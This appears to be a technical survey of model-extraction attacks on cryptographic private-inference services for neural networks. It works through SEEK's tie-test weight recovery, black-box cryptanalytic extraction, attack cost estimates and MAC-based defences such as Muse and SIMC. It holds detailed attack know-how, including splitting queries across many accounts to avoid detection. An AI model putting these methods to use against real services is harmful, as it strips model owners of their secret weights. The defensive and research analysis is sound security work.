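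To check later whether the tie still holds, the client makes two queries, adding a small number $\epsilon$ to the first tied logit in one and to the second in the other. If the tie holds, each query returns the class whose logit was raised. If the logits now differ by more than $\epsilon$, both queries return the same class.

### Reading a hidden value

In Chen and Fan's attack, the client picks one hidden value $y$ and applies shifts that cancel completely as long as $y$ satisfies a certain condition. While they cancel, nothing else in the network changes, so the tie holds. Chen and Fan reject the alternative of mapping all the critical points that shifts in a layer can produce and working out the weights from their shape, because the map becomes too complicated for layers far from the output.

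The shifts depend on the sign of $y$. To find it, the client first subtracts 1 from $y$ before ReLU. If $y$ is positive, the output drops and the tie breaks. Otherwise, the output stays 0 and the tie holds.

For a negative $y$, the client adds a growing number $\eta$ before ReLU:

$$\text{ReLU}(y + \eta) = 0 \quad\text{as long as}\quad \eta \leq -y.$$

The tie breaks once $\eta$ exceeds $-y$, which gives the client the hidden value.

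For a positive $y$, the client subtracts $\eta$ before ReLU and adds it back afterwards:

$$\text{ReLU}(y - \eta) + \eta = y \quad\text{as long as}\quad \eta \leq y.$$

Beyond that point ReLU outputs 0, the sum is $\eta$ instead of $y$, and the tie breaks. In both cases the client finds the boundary by bisection.

The second hidden value of the small network, for example, is −3. The client keeps the input $(1, 0)$ and the shift of 7 on the first logit, and uses $\epsilon = 1$ for the tie test.

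| Added before ReLU | Input of ReLU | Output of ReLU | Logits | Labels in the two test queries | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | 0 | (8, 8) | first, second | holds |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | (18, 3) | first, first | broken |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | (10, 7) | first, first | broken |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | (8, 8) | first, second | holds |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | (8, 8) | first, second | holds |

The first row shows that the hidden value isn't positive. The other rows place the boundary between 3 and 4, and since the small network uses whole numbers, the hidden value is −3. This took ten queries. The input was $(1, 0)$ and there are no biases, so −3 is also the weight in the second row and first column of $W_1$. The client didn't need to know any other weight to find this one.

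The first hidden value, 2, illustrates the positive case. Subtracting 1 changes the logits to $(7, 5)$, which breaks the tie. With $\eta = 2$, the output is $\text{ReLU}(0) + 2 = 2$ and the tie holds. With $\eta = 3$, the output is 3 and the logits are $(9, 11)$, so the tie breaks. To run this last test in Delphi, the client enters the share 438 instead of 441 and the mask 637 instead of 640, but the mask it encrypted is still 640.

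### Safe errors in smart cards

The idea comes from attacks on hardware. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes an attacker who disturbs a device such as a smart card while it computes with a secret key. The attacker learns key bits just from whether the device still produces the correct answer. Checking the result before sending it doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can still see whether the check failed.

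*The Montgomery Powering Ladder* (Joye and Yen, 2003) describes a card that computes $g^k$ for a secret exponent $k$ by working through the bits of $k$. A simple program squares a number for each bit and multiplies by $g$ only if the bit is 1. An attacker who measures the card's power use or timing may notice the missing multiplications, so a protected version always multiplies and discards the result when the bit is 0. But this protection helps an attacker who can disturb the computation. If the attacker disturbs the multiplication for one bit and the final result is still correct, the card must have discarded that multiplication, so the bit is 0. If the final result is wrong, the bit is 1.

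In SEEK, the client's shift replaces the physical fault, and ReLU discards the shift when its input stays below zero. The hardware attack finds one bit from one fault, while the client in SEEK can find an entire number by repeating the test with shifts of different sizes. The client also has to create the tie first, because otherwise most small changes inside the network would leave the label unchanged.

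### From hidden values to weights

If the client reads all the hidden values at enough critical points, it knows the inputs and outputs of every linear layer and can solve for the weights. Chen and Fan simplify this by overwriting the layer's input as in the logits attack, with all zeros for the biases and then a single non-zero entry $\Delta$ for the weights. If $b$ is a bias and $y$ the matching output for $\Delta$, the weight is

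$$w = \frac{y - b}{\Delta}.$$

The client sets this input first, then searches for a tie by shifting values close to the output. The search leaves the layer under study unchanged, and the client can use the same tie to read many of the layer's outputs.

A larger $\Delta$ reduces the effect of errors in $y$ and $b$. For a convolution with $n$ input channels and filters of $k_h \times k_w$ pixels, Chen and Fan use $\Delta = \sqrt{n k_h k_w / 4}$, which is 12 for 64 channels and 3×3 filters. They don't explain this choice. Layers with more inputs usually have smaller weights, so scaling $\Delta$ this way probably keeps the hidden values at a similar size in every layer.

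Convolutions also let the client amplify the signal. Shifting the value at one position of a large image may barely affect the logits. But a convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so the client can make the same hidden value appear at many positions. All the copies cross zero at the same $\eta$, and the client can shift them together. Making these copies is easy when the client is recovering a bias, because an all-zero input gives the same value at every position of an output channel.

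For the weights, the client spaces the non-zero entries exactly one filter width apart. Suppose a one-dimensional filter has the weights $(a, b, c)$ and the input is $(0, \Delta, 0, 0, \Delta, 0)$. Each group of three neighbouring entries contains just one $\Delta$, so without biases the layer outputs

$$(\Delta c,\ \Delta b,\ \Delta a,\ \Delta c,\ \Delta b,\ \Delta a).$$

The client shifts the first and fourth values together to find $c$, the second and fifth to find $b$, and the third and sixth to find $a$. In two dimensions, a 3×3 filter produces a repeating pattern of nine values, each of which appears 361 times on a 57×57 feature map.

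If a max-pooling layer comes before ReLU, the client first applies large negative shifts to the other values in the window, so that the layer selects the value the client wants to read. When pooling windows overlap, the same value appears in several outputs, and the client has to add $\eta$ back to all of them. The large negative shifts change the logits, so the client has to apply them before it searches for the tie.

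Where a skip connection joins a layer's output, the client chooses the inputs to the branch it is studying, sets the other branch's inputs to zero, and reads the sum at the next ReLU.

### The last layer

No ReLU follows the last linear layer, so the client can't use the same test there. It overwrites the layer's input and adds a number to one of the logits until two classes tie. With an input of all zeros, if classes 1 and 2 tie after the client has added $t_1$ and $t_2$ to their logits, then

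$$b_1 - b_2 = t_2 - t_1.$$

The client can find the difference between two weights by setting one input entry to a known number and repeating the search. If there are more than two classes, it can lower the other logits so far that only the two it wants to compare can be the largest.

The client can't find the individual weights, because adding the same number to every logit never changes the label. In the small network, the client finds the difference between the two rows of $W_2$, which is $(-2, 3, -3)$. A copy with $(-2, 3, -3)$ in the first row and zeros in the second would return the same label for every input and every shift.

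For each of the 512 inputs to ResNet-18's last layer, the client knows the weights up to an additive constant shared by all classes. It knows the biases up to one more constant, so 513 numbers remain undetermined. Labels and softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the client's copy still gives both correctly, even though the service never released the probabilities.

A client that follows the protocol can't determine the scale of the logits, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). In SEEK, the deviating client compares the logits with shifts of known size, which determines the scale.

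### Attacking layers separately

A SEEK client only has to know whether the tie broke, so it doesn't have to work backwards from the output as the client in the logits attack does. Because it controls the input of the layer under study and reads the output at the next ReLU, it needs no weights from any other layer. Chen and Fan point out that many clients could therefore attack different layers at the same time.

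This also helps a Delphi client that prepares queries in batches. The client can't prepare a whole bisection at once, because each step depends on the previous result, but one batch can contain the next step for thousands of weights.

Attacks on ordinary prediction services also use ties between classes. The attacker traces the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie, and looks for bends where a neuron switches on or off. These bends reveal the neuron's weights, but the attacker has to recover the layers in order, starting with the first. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* reports the first complete attack of this kind on trained deep networks using only labels. The networks had 4 or 6 hidden layers of just 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural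 Networks* (2026) speeds up one step of such attacks by several orders of magnitude and applies the faster step to LeNet-5, a small image network with max-pooling.

Some neurons hardly ever switch, whatever the input. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that even one neuron that is almost always on can block the attack unless the attacker recovers its weights by other means. For some neurons, the number of queries needed to see a switch grows exponentially with depth. Ito, Miura and Todo get around this by inferring the missing weights from the next layer, which gives a copy that works as long as those neurons don't switch. A deviating client avoids this problem because it can switch any neuron by shifting its ReLU's input.

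### The experiment on ResNet-18

Chen and Fan tested SEEK on the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters. SEEK used an average of 45.8 model calls per parameter, or about half a billion for the whole network. The average relative error was $6.68 \times 10^{-6}$ for biases and $4.35 \times 10^{-5}$ for weights. Their abstract gives a looser bound of 0.03%, which *Shuffling is Not Enough* cites.

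A tie test takes two calls, so 45.8 calls are enough for about 23 tests. SEEK recovers weights to an average precision of one part in 23,000, which requires 14 or 15 bits. A call that only distinguishes between two classes yields at most one bit, so SEEK uses about three times the minimum number of calls for a method of this kind. Biases are probably more accurate than weights because they repeat at every position of a channel, and because the client subtracts a bias to find each weight, so any error in the bias also affects the weight.

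Weights closer to the output tended to have larger errors, except in the last layer. Suppose that changing a neuron's output by 1 changes the gap between the tied logits by $k$. The client notices a change only once the gap exceeds $\epsilon$, so it overshoots the true boundary by about

$$\frac{\epsilon}{|k|}.$$

For a neuron just before the last layer, $k$ is the difference between its weights for the two tied classes. In the small network, the second neuron has weights 2 and −1, so $k = 3$. If the weights were 2 and 1.99, $k$ would be 0.01, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the client would overshoot by 10. A change made farther from the output passes through more layers and is less likely to move both logits by the same amount. Chen and Fan recommend repeating the measurement at other critical points, where different classes may tie. Shifting many copies of a hidden value together also helps,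 because their effects on the gap add up.

The experiment appears to be a simulation. Chen and Fan probably added the shifts directly to the hidden values of an ordinary network. They implemented the network in PyTorch and name no library for homomorphic encryption or secure computation. They count model calls but report no running times or network traffic for the attack. They also don't state whether the averages cover all 11.7 million parameters or a sample, or how often the extracted network predicts the same class as the original.

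A simulation is enough to show that the tie test works in a deep network, because the protocol's algebra guarantees that a client can add the shifts. It doesn't show how well the attack works in fixed-point arithmetic. PyTorch normally uses floating-point numbers, which allow very small shifts, but in a protocol with eight fractional bits the smallest shift is $1/256$. If a neuron has little influence on the tied logits, rounding in later layers could hide the change. Some protocols also make small random errors when they round, so the logits could differ between two queries with identical settings. The client would then need a larger $\epsilon$ or repeated queries.

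The client could also round its estimates to the fixed-point grid, as in the logits attack. With eight fractional bits, rounding gives the exact weight if the estimate is within $1/512$ of it. A relative error of $4.35 \times 10^{-5}$ is small enough for any weight below about 45 in magnitude. But this error is an average, and neurons with little influence on the tie could have much larger errors.

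A related attack on hardware suggests that a full-precision simulation can make a safe-error attack look easier than it is. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who uses a laser to force single bits of a network's weights to 1. If the prediction scores stay the same, the bit was probably 1 already. The attack easily recovered most of the bits when the stored weights had 8 bits and the rest of the computation used full precision, as in many simulations. It became harder when the hidden values and scores also had 8 bits. Even then, with about 1,500 specially chosen inputs, it recovered at least 90% of the most significant bits. The result doesn't carry over directly to a client who sees only labels, because these attackers alter weights and see scores.

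The ResNet-20 attack in *Shuffling is Not Enough* ran on real encrypted transcripts, but it didn't use ties, so it didn't test whether ties are reliable in a real protocol.

### Other activations and decision trees

Chen and Fan tested SEEK only with ReLU. They expect it to carry over to other activation functions, which is convincing for piecewise linear ones because the tie can still break where two pieces meet. For example, leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 for negative numbers turns −3 into −0.3. If the client adds $\eta$ before the activation and subtracts $0.1\eta$ after it, the output stays at −0.3 until $\eta$ reaches 3. With $\eta = 4$, the output is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and the tie breaks. Once the client has measured the old value this way, it can also subtract the part that leaks through when it overwrites the output.

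Smooth functions such as swish have no corner, and Chen and Fan don't work out a tie test for the almost straight part of the curve or estimate its error.

They don't discuss the quadratic activations that Delphi can use, but the algebra allows a similar test. If the client adds 1 to one factor of the square, the layer outputs $(y + 1)y = y^2 + y$. The client then subtracts a guess $g$ from the output. This restores $y^2$, and so keeps the tie, only if $g = y$. For $y = -3$, the altered product is 6, and subtracting −3 restores the original 9. Nobody appears to have tried this on a trained network.

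Chen and Fan also propose attacking private inference on decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of comparisons between an input feature and a secret threshold. A client that could shift the compared value could find the threshold by observing where the prediction changes. But a client can often do this without deviating, by varying the input feature, so deviating would help mainly with comparisons that ordinary inputs rarely reach. The attack would also require a protocol that lets the client alter values between comparisons. Chen and Fan don't name one, and they leave the security analysis to future work.

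## How many queries deviation saves

A client that only wants a cheap substitute for the service doesn't need to recover the weights. Chen and Fan distinguish four targets for an extraction attack, from hardest to easiest. Exact extraction recovers every weight. Functionally equivalent extraction produces a network that gives the same output as the original on every input, though its weights may be rescaled. Fidelity extraction produces one that usually agrees with the original on some chosen kind of input. Task accuracy extraction only needs to produce one that does the task about as well as the original.

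Fidelity takes few queries because the attacker can train a substitute on the server's answers, and training estimates whatever those answers don't determine. Chen and Fan list such attacks that need less than one query per weight. For functional equivalence, the attacker has to recover every neuron, including those that ordinary inputs rarely switch. Even if the attacker sees the logits, this takes about 10 queries per weight for networks two layers deep and about 200 for networks four layers deep. A deviating client recovers exact weights with $1/n_c$ queries per weight if it sees the logits, and about 50 if it sees only the label.

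Query counts from different papers often don't measure the same thing. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) sorts attacks on image classifiers by the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goals, and finds that only a small fraction of them are comparable.

### Extracting a network from outside

Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared their attack with a black-box attack, which sends ordinary inputs and uses only the outputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat the network like a cipher whose key is the weights. Their attack relies on the kink in ReLU. While no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear, so the second difference

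$$f(x + h) + f(x - h) - 2f(x)$$

is zero. If exactly one neuron has the value zero at $x$, only that neuron contributes to the difference, and everything else cancels.

In the small network, the input $(4, 3)$ gives the hidden values $(5, 0, 19)$, so the second neuron is at its kink. The first logit is −14 at this input. One step to either side along the first input, it is −13 and −9, so the second difference is $-13 - 9 + 28 = 6$. The second difference is 8 along the second input, and 2 when both inputs move one step in the same direction. The attacker doesn't know the neuron's outgoing weight, which is 2, but can conclude from the ratio $3 : 4 : 1$ that the incoming weights are proportional to $(-3, 4)$ or $(3, -4)$. If the two weights had the same sign, the ratio would be $3 : 4 : 7$.

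This measurement takes only seven queries. Most of the queries go to finding the input $(4, 3)$, a search that a deviating client can skip. An attacker who follows the protocol has to search along lines for places where the slope changes, and do this for every neuron. It then works out the neurons' signs, strips off the layer and starts on the next one.

Carlini and colleagues call two networks $f$ and $g$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set $S$ if

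$$\Pr_{x \in S}\bigl[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \leq \varepsilon\,\bigr] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" reports an attack that extracted a digit classifier with about 100,000 weights in under an hour, using some three million queries, with a worst-case error of about $2^{-25}$. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, may send any input and sees the complete output, which the network computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

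### Where 22 to 312 comes from

Lehmkuhl and colleagues give the saving as 22 to 312 times in the Muse abstract and 24 to 312 times in their slides. The second range follows from Carlini and colleagues' results if the deviating client needs one query per weight, as it does for a network with a single output. Each network's name in the table below gives its number of inputs, the width of each hidden layer and its number of outputs.

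| Network | Weights | Black-box queries | Black-box queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 30 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 206 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 227 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 65,500 | 312 |

(Carlini and colleagues list 420 weights for the 10-20-20-1 network, but $200 + 400 + 20$ is 620. With 420, its ratio would be 334, above the top of the published range.)

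Both ends of the range match, so these are very likely the networks behind the comparison. It's unclear where the abstract's 22 comes from.

The ratio varies so much because the number of queries the black-box attack needs depends largely on the number of hidden neurons. It uses between about 3,000 and 23,000 queries per hidden neuron. Each neuron has 784 incoming weights in the first two rows but only ten in the last, so the attack uses fewer queries per weight in the first two. The ratio of 312 comes from a toy network with 20 hidden neurons, and the lower end of the range is probably a better guide to networks with wide layers.

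Lehmkuhl and colleagues also tested larger networks, with 60 times as many parameters. If they were counting from the largest network in the table, that is about six million parameters. The range of 22 to 312 doesn't cover these networks, because Carlini and colleagues have no results at that size.

The comparison also favors the black-box attacker by assuming it sees 64-bit outputs. An honest client of a private inference service sees fixed-point outputs with far fewer digits, and the 2020 attack relies on second differences, which are sensitive to rounding. Under the same protocol, that attack would probably need more queries than the table shows, if it worked at all.

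### Black-box attacks since 2020

The baseline has improved a good deal, mostly in computing time. The 2020 attack needed a manageable number of queries, but working out the neurons' signs could take exponential time. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) credits Canales-Martínez and colleagues with a polynomial-time version in 2024. Later papers made the attack faster in practice and extended it to deeper networks, other activation functions and convolutional networks.

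Liu and colleagues remove the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture of the convolutional layers. Each recovered weight vector has zeros at the pixels its neuron ignores. The attacker can infer the filter's size and stride from the pattern of zeros, and the padding and number of channels from repeated values. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries. A Delphi client already knows the layer sizes, so it gains little from this.

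Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a polynomial-time attack at Eurocrypt 2025 for attackers who see only labels. It isn't always polynomial in practice because some neurons rarely switch, a problem Ito and colleagues studied. The large speed-up in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* comes from a faster way to sort already-found points by neuron, so it reduces computation but not queries.

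*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that exploits how hidden values in private inference wrap around the modulus when they get too large. In the small network, the inputs $(103, 80)$, $(104, 80)$ and $(105, 80)$ give the third neuron the values 503, 504 and 505. Modulo 1009, 505 counts as −504, so ReLU turns it into 0. The first logit goes from −355 to −360 and then jumps to 140.

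From a jump like this, the client learns that a hidden value has just passed 504. From a kink, it learns only that a hidden value has passed zero, which stays true if the server multiplies all of the neuron's weights by the same number. The wraparound therefore also provides information about the weights' actual size, and it doesn't require a kink in the activation function. Zhang and colleagues recovered all the parameters of networks with smooth, unbounded activations, at much lower numerical precision than earlier attacks required. These networks had layers wider than their inputs ("expansive" networks), which earlier attacks generally couldn't handle.

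The client in this attack sends only valid messages but picks unusual inputs, which even a protocol proven secure against malicious clients allows. A server that blocks every shift would still be vulnerable to this attack unless it also kept hidden values from wrapping around.

### Whether the ratio still holds

No published study appears to have tested a deviating client and the newer black-box attacks on the same networks, so the 22- to 312-fold saving applies only to the comparison with the 2020 attack. The advantage has probably shrunk on small networks. Zhang and colleagues' method for finding a neuron's sign needs 30% to 74% fewer queries than Neuron Wiggle, a widely used technique for that step. But even if every step of the 2020 attack needed 74% fewer queries, a deviating client would still need 6 to 81 times fewer on the networks in the table.

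A deviating client's advantage over a black-box attacker may well be larger for classifiers than the published range, which comes from six networks with a single output each. With ten classes, a deviating client that sees the logits needs about a tenth as many queries per weight. A black-box attacker can use the extra outputs too, but it still has to search for every neuron's kink, so its query count probably drops by a much smaller factor.

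If the client sees only labels, deviation saves queries almost entirely in deep networks. Chen and Fan list an earlier black-box attack that recovers single-layer models from labels with 20 to 50 queries per parameter, about the same as SEEK's 45.8. But SEEK achieves this rate on an 18-layer network, where a black-box attacker could face neurons that it can hardly ever switch.

### Copying a model instead

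*Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples* (Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes how a client copied a digit classifier that ran entirely under homomorphic encryption. The client sees only class labels and has no shares to alter. It starts with 1,000 labelled images, brightens the pixels of each digit by four different amounts and asks the server to label the results. It then trains a new network on both sets of images.

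The abstract's figure of 5,000 queries includes the 1,000 images whose labels the client already had, so the attack took 4,000 queries. The copy classified 88% or 89% of images correctly (the paper gives both figures), compared with 96% for the original. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested the copy on the original's training images, but tested the original on separate ones.

It's also hard to tell how much the queries contributed. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and a simple classifier trained on 1,000 labelled digits often gets close to 88% without querying a server. Every copy in the experiment used at least 1,000 answers from the server, so there is no baseline without queries.

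The copy is a weaker result than the weights. It has four layers where the original has two, so it can't reveal any of the original's weights. An accuracy of 89% also doesn't mean that the two networks agree on 89% of images, since they can make different mistakes, and the copy needn't match the original on inputs unlike digits. These limits may not matter to a client that just wants to stop paying for predictions, but they matter more if the client wants to study the original's errors or reconstruct training data from its weights.

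The experiment is more convincing about detection. An ordinary service can look for long runs of nearly identical images, but Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that any similarity score the server computed here would be encrypted with a key that only the client holds.

### The price of a ResNet-18

For the ImageNet version of ResNet-18, which has 1,000 classes, the logits attack needs about 11,700 queries and SEEK needs about 536 million. An attacker sends queries one after another, which leaves no idle time for Delphi's preprocessing, so the attacker has to wait for both the preprocessing and online phases of every query.

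*CryptoNite* (2021) timed Delphi's code on ResNet-18 with Tiny-ImageNet images. Preprocessing took 1,594 seconds and the online phase 68.5, nearly 28 minutes in all. Private inference has since become much faster. *Jaguar* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid protocol that replaces garbled circuits with more efficient methods based on oblivious transfer, and reports 7.9 seconds for ResNet-18 on full-size ImageNet images over a local network. Like Delphi, the protocol assumes that the client follows the rules, and it leaves both parties with additive shares after each linear layer, so the same shifts should work.

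The traffic figures in the table are based on the 962 mebibytes per query that Jeong and colleagues report for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is larger than ResNet-18, so the figures are upper limits for ResNet-18.

| | Logits attack | SEEK |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 11,700 | 536 million |
| Time with Delphi's code | 225 days | 28,000 years |
| Time with Jaguar | 26 hours | 134 years |
| Traffic with Jaguar | up to 12 terabytes | up to 540 petabytes |

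The logits attack is practical against a fast protocol. Even if the 512 inputs of ResNet-18's last layer raise the count to 22,000 queries, the attack takes about two days with Jaguar. A slower connection or extra queries to handle rounding would add time, but probably not enough to deter a determined client. If the server had kept a public network and retrained only the last layer, the client would need only 513 queries to recover the secret weights, which would take a little over an hour.

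With Delphi's original code, the same attack is slow but feasible. The 225-day estimate is optimistic because the network that *CryptoNite* timed was for Tiny-ImageNet, which has only 200 classes. Against that network, the client would get at most 200 equations per query and need about 56,000 queries, or three years. It would also have to receive the tens of gigabytes of preprocessing data that Garimella and colleagues measured for each query.

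Running SEEK on a whole ResNet-18 is impractical for a single client under either protocol. If the service charged one cent per query, the logits attack would cost about $117. SEEK would cost about $5.4 million, far more than training a ResNet-18. A client could use SEEK on a small network or on part of a large one. ResNet-18's first layer has 9,408 weights, and recovering them would take about 39 days with Jaguar.

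If 1,000 clients share the work of SEEK, it takes 49 days instead of 134 years. The total number of queries stays the same, however, so the server would have to answer 1,000 of them at a time for seven weeks, at up to about a terabit per second. Few services could handle that load, and any service would notice it.

The logits attack can be split across accounts just as well. The client needs the later layers' weights to solve its equations but not to choose its shifts, so it can send all its queries first and solve the equations afterwards. But it then can't use the recovered weights to pick the sets of neurons that give the smallest errors. With 1,000 accounts, each sends about 12 queries, which a server that counts queries per account couldn't distinguish from ordinary use.

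## Binding the client to its shares with authentication codes

The attacks work because the server can't tell an altered number from an unaltered one. A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag, made with the server's secret key, that lets the server detect a changed share. In private inference, the key is a random number $\alpha$ modulo $p$, and the tag of a hidden value $y$ is $\alpha y$. The parties hold additive shares of both $y$ and its tag, so the client knows neither the tag nor $\alpha$.

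If the client adds $\delta$ to its share of $y$, the correct tag changes too:

$$\alpha(y + \delta) = \alpha y + \alpha\delta.$$

To hide the shift, the client must add $\alpha\delta$ to its share of the tag. It knows $\delta$ but not $\alpha$, so it has to add a guess $g$, which is right only if $\alpha = g/\delta$ modulo the prime $p$. The server drew $\alpha$ at random from $p$ values, and exactly one satisfies this equation, so the client succeeds with probability $1/p$ whatever shift and guess it chooses. Xu and colleagues give this bound as $2^{-\lfloor \log_2 p \rfloor}$, rounded to a power of two.

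### Catching a shift in the small network

In the small network, the second hidden value is −3, or 1006 modulo 1009. The client's share is 157 and the server's is 849. If $\alpha = 346$, the tag is $346 \times 1006 \equiv 980$ modulo 1009, which the parties might hold as shares 612 and 368.

The parties compare two tags, because reconstructing the number and its tag from their shares would reveal the hidden value to whoever did it. The first tag comes from the linear layer. The activation step computes the second from the shares the parties actually enter. Each party subtracts its share of the first tag from its share of the second. The client sends its result to the server, which adds the two results.

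| | Honest client | Client adds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Share the client enters | 157 | 161 |
| Number that enters the activation | 1006, that is −3 | 1 |
| Tag from the linear layer | 980 | 980 |
| Tag from the activation step | 980 | 346 |
| Difference modulo 1009 | 0 | 375 |

For an honest client the difference is 0, from which the server learns nothing about −3. For the deviating client it is 375, or $4\alpha$, and the server stops the run. The client could subtract 375 from the result it sends, but it would first have to guess that number.

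The server can check a whole network with one number by multiplying each difference by a random number and adding up the results. Without the multipliers, changes could cancel out. If the client adds 4 in one position and subtracts 4 in another, the differences are 375 and 634, which add up to 0 modulo 1009. The server therefore draws the multipliers only after the client has entered everything. With the multipliers 17 and 903, the sum is 720 modulo 1009, and because it isn't 0, the server detects the changes.

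A prime as small as 1009 would give the client a real chance of guessing correctly. Even with a 20-bit prime like Gazelle's, about one attempt in a million succeeds. SIMC's *Artifact Appendix*, which explains how to reproduce that protocol's measurements, uses a 44-bit prime, as do Xu and colleagues.

### Muse

Muse (Lehmkuhl et al.) adds authentication tags to Delphi's preprocessing. The tags commit the client to the masks it encrypted and the shares it decrypted, so it can't enter different numbers into the circuits.

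The server computes the tags in the linear layers, where it already multiplies the client's encrypted numbers by its weights and can multiply them by $\alpha$ in the same way. It then subtracts a random number, so that each party gets a share of the tag. In the small network, the tag of the client's share 157 is 845. If the server subtracts 500, the client receives 345. To use 161 instead, the client would need 720, and it can't compute that number without $\alpha$.

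The client then needs circuit labels for the bits of 157, but plain oblivious transfer can't check that it asks for the right ones. The check would have to compare all ten bits together with the authenticated number, and the sender sees none of those bits. The client also can't send 157 and its tag to the server for checking, because the server would add its own share, 849, and learn the hidden value.

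Muse replaces the transfer with a protocol for conditional disclosure of secrets. The protocol checks the client's number without showing it to the server and releases the matching labels only if the number is valid.

Such a protocol can compute the labels on authenticated shares. If $L_0$ and $L_1$ are the two labels for a bit $b$, the client should get

$$L_0 + b(L_1 - L_0).$$

The parties also have to check that each $b$ is 0 or 1, by checking that $b(b-1) = 0$, and that the bits add up to the authenticated number. They can withhold the labels from a cheating client by adding a random multiple of any error to each label. An honest client's error is 0, so it gets the correct labels, while a cheating client gets random strings. This is one possible construction, but it fits two things Lehmkuhl and colleagues report about Muse. The protocol switches between authenticated shares and labels,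 and they developed a way to generate Beaver triples 8 to 12.5 times faster than before. Each multiplication of secret numbers uses up a triple, and this construction needs several multiplications for every bit of every number the client enters.

Once the client has the right labels, the rest of the run is almost the same as in Delphi, because garbling already protects the circuits' outputs.

### What Muse costs

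Muse is slower than Delphi but faster than earlier protocols that resist malicious parties. Lehmkuhl and colleagues compare it with Overdrive, a protocol that can compute any function securely even if a party cheats. Their benchmark is a small convolutional network from the MiniONN paper that classifies CIFAR-10 images.

| | Muse against Delphi | Muse against Overdrive |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing time | about 2.2 times as long | about 21 times faster |
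| Preprocessing communication | about 20 times as much | not listed separately |
| Online time | about 2.2 times as long | about 8.6 times faster |

Across their benchmarks, they put Muse's online phase at 1.7 to 2.2 times the duration of the equivalent semi-honest protocol's, with 1.4 times the communication. Against earlier protocols that resist malicious clients, Muse is 13.4 to 21 times faster overall and uses 2 to 3.6 times less communication. (The slides give 4.6 times for bandwidth.)

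Later papers report a higher overhead for Muse than this. Xu and colleagues write that its computation and communication are both at least 15 times Delphi's, and Fang and colleagues repeat the figure. The slides support a factor that large only for communication. For a server with plenty of bandwidth, Muse's preprocessing takes a little over twice as long as Delphi's, but over a slow connection, data transfer could take up most of the time.

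The published code is a proof of concept. Lehmkuhl and colleagues say that some components needed for full security are unfinished, but that these don't affect the benchmarks.

### SIMC and the labels as pads

Xu and colleagues point out that almost 99% of Muse's communication comes from the activation layers. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reduces this communication by letting the client enter any value into the circuit and checking it afterwards. The client gets its input labels by ordinary oblivious transfer, in a version secure against a malicious receiver. If it enters 161 instead of 157, the circuit computes ReLU of the wrong number, but the client also gets a tag that doesn't match the one from the linear layer.

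For this to work, the activation step must produce shares of $\alpha$ times the number that entered it. Multiplying by $\alpha$ inside a garbled circuit would take a very large number of gates. SIMC avoids this by using the circuit's output labels. For each output bit, the server holds two random labels and the client holds one of them. A label can therefore serve as a one-time pad, a random string that is combined bit by bit (XORed) with a single message to encrypt it.

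For each output bit, the server draws a random number $\tau$. It encrypts $\tau$ with the label for 0 and $\tau + \alpha$ with the label for 1, and sends both. The client can decrypt only one, which becomes its share. The server keeps $-\tau$ as its share, so the two shares add up to 0 if the bit is 0 and to $\alpha$ if it is 1. Each party multiplies its share for each bit by that bit's power of two and adds the results to get a share of the tag of the whole number.

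The first hidden value is 2, which is 10 in binary, and $\alpha$ is again 346. The higher bits are zero and don't change the total, so only these two matter here.

| Bit | Value | $\tau$ | Encrypted with the label for 0 | Encrypted with the label for 1 | Client decrypts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 120 | 120 | 466 | 120 |
| Twos | 1 | 805 | 805 | 142 | 142 |

The client's share is $120 + 2 \times 142 = 404$. The server's share is $-(120 + 2 \times 805)$, or 288 modulo 1009. The shares sum to 692, which is $346 \times 2$, although the client never saw 2 or 346. The server prepares similar pairs for the bits of ReLU's output, which give the parties shares of that output and of its tag.

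The client could still alter its share of the output, or of the output's tag, before the next linear layer. Let $t$ be the layer's input and $d$ its supposed tag. The client encrypts its shares of both, and the server computes, under encryption,

$$\alpha^3 t - \alpha^2 d = \alpha^2(\alpha t - d).$$

This number is zero if $d$ is the correct tag. The server adds it to the tag differences in the final check and releases its share of the logits only if the total is zero. Until then, a cheating client sees only random-looking shares, so SIMC can safely leave the check until the end.

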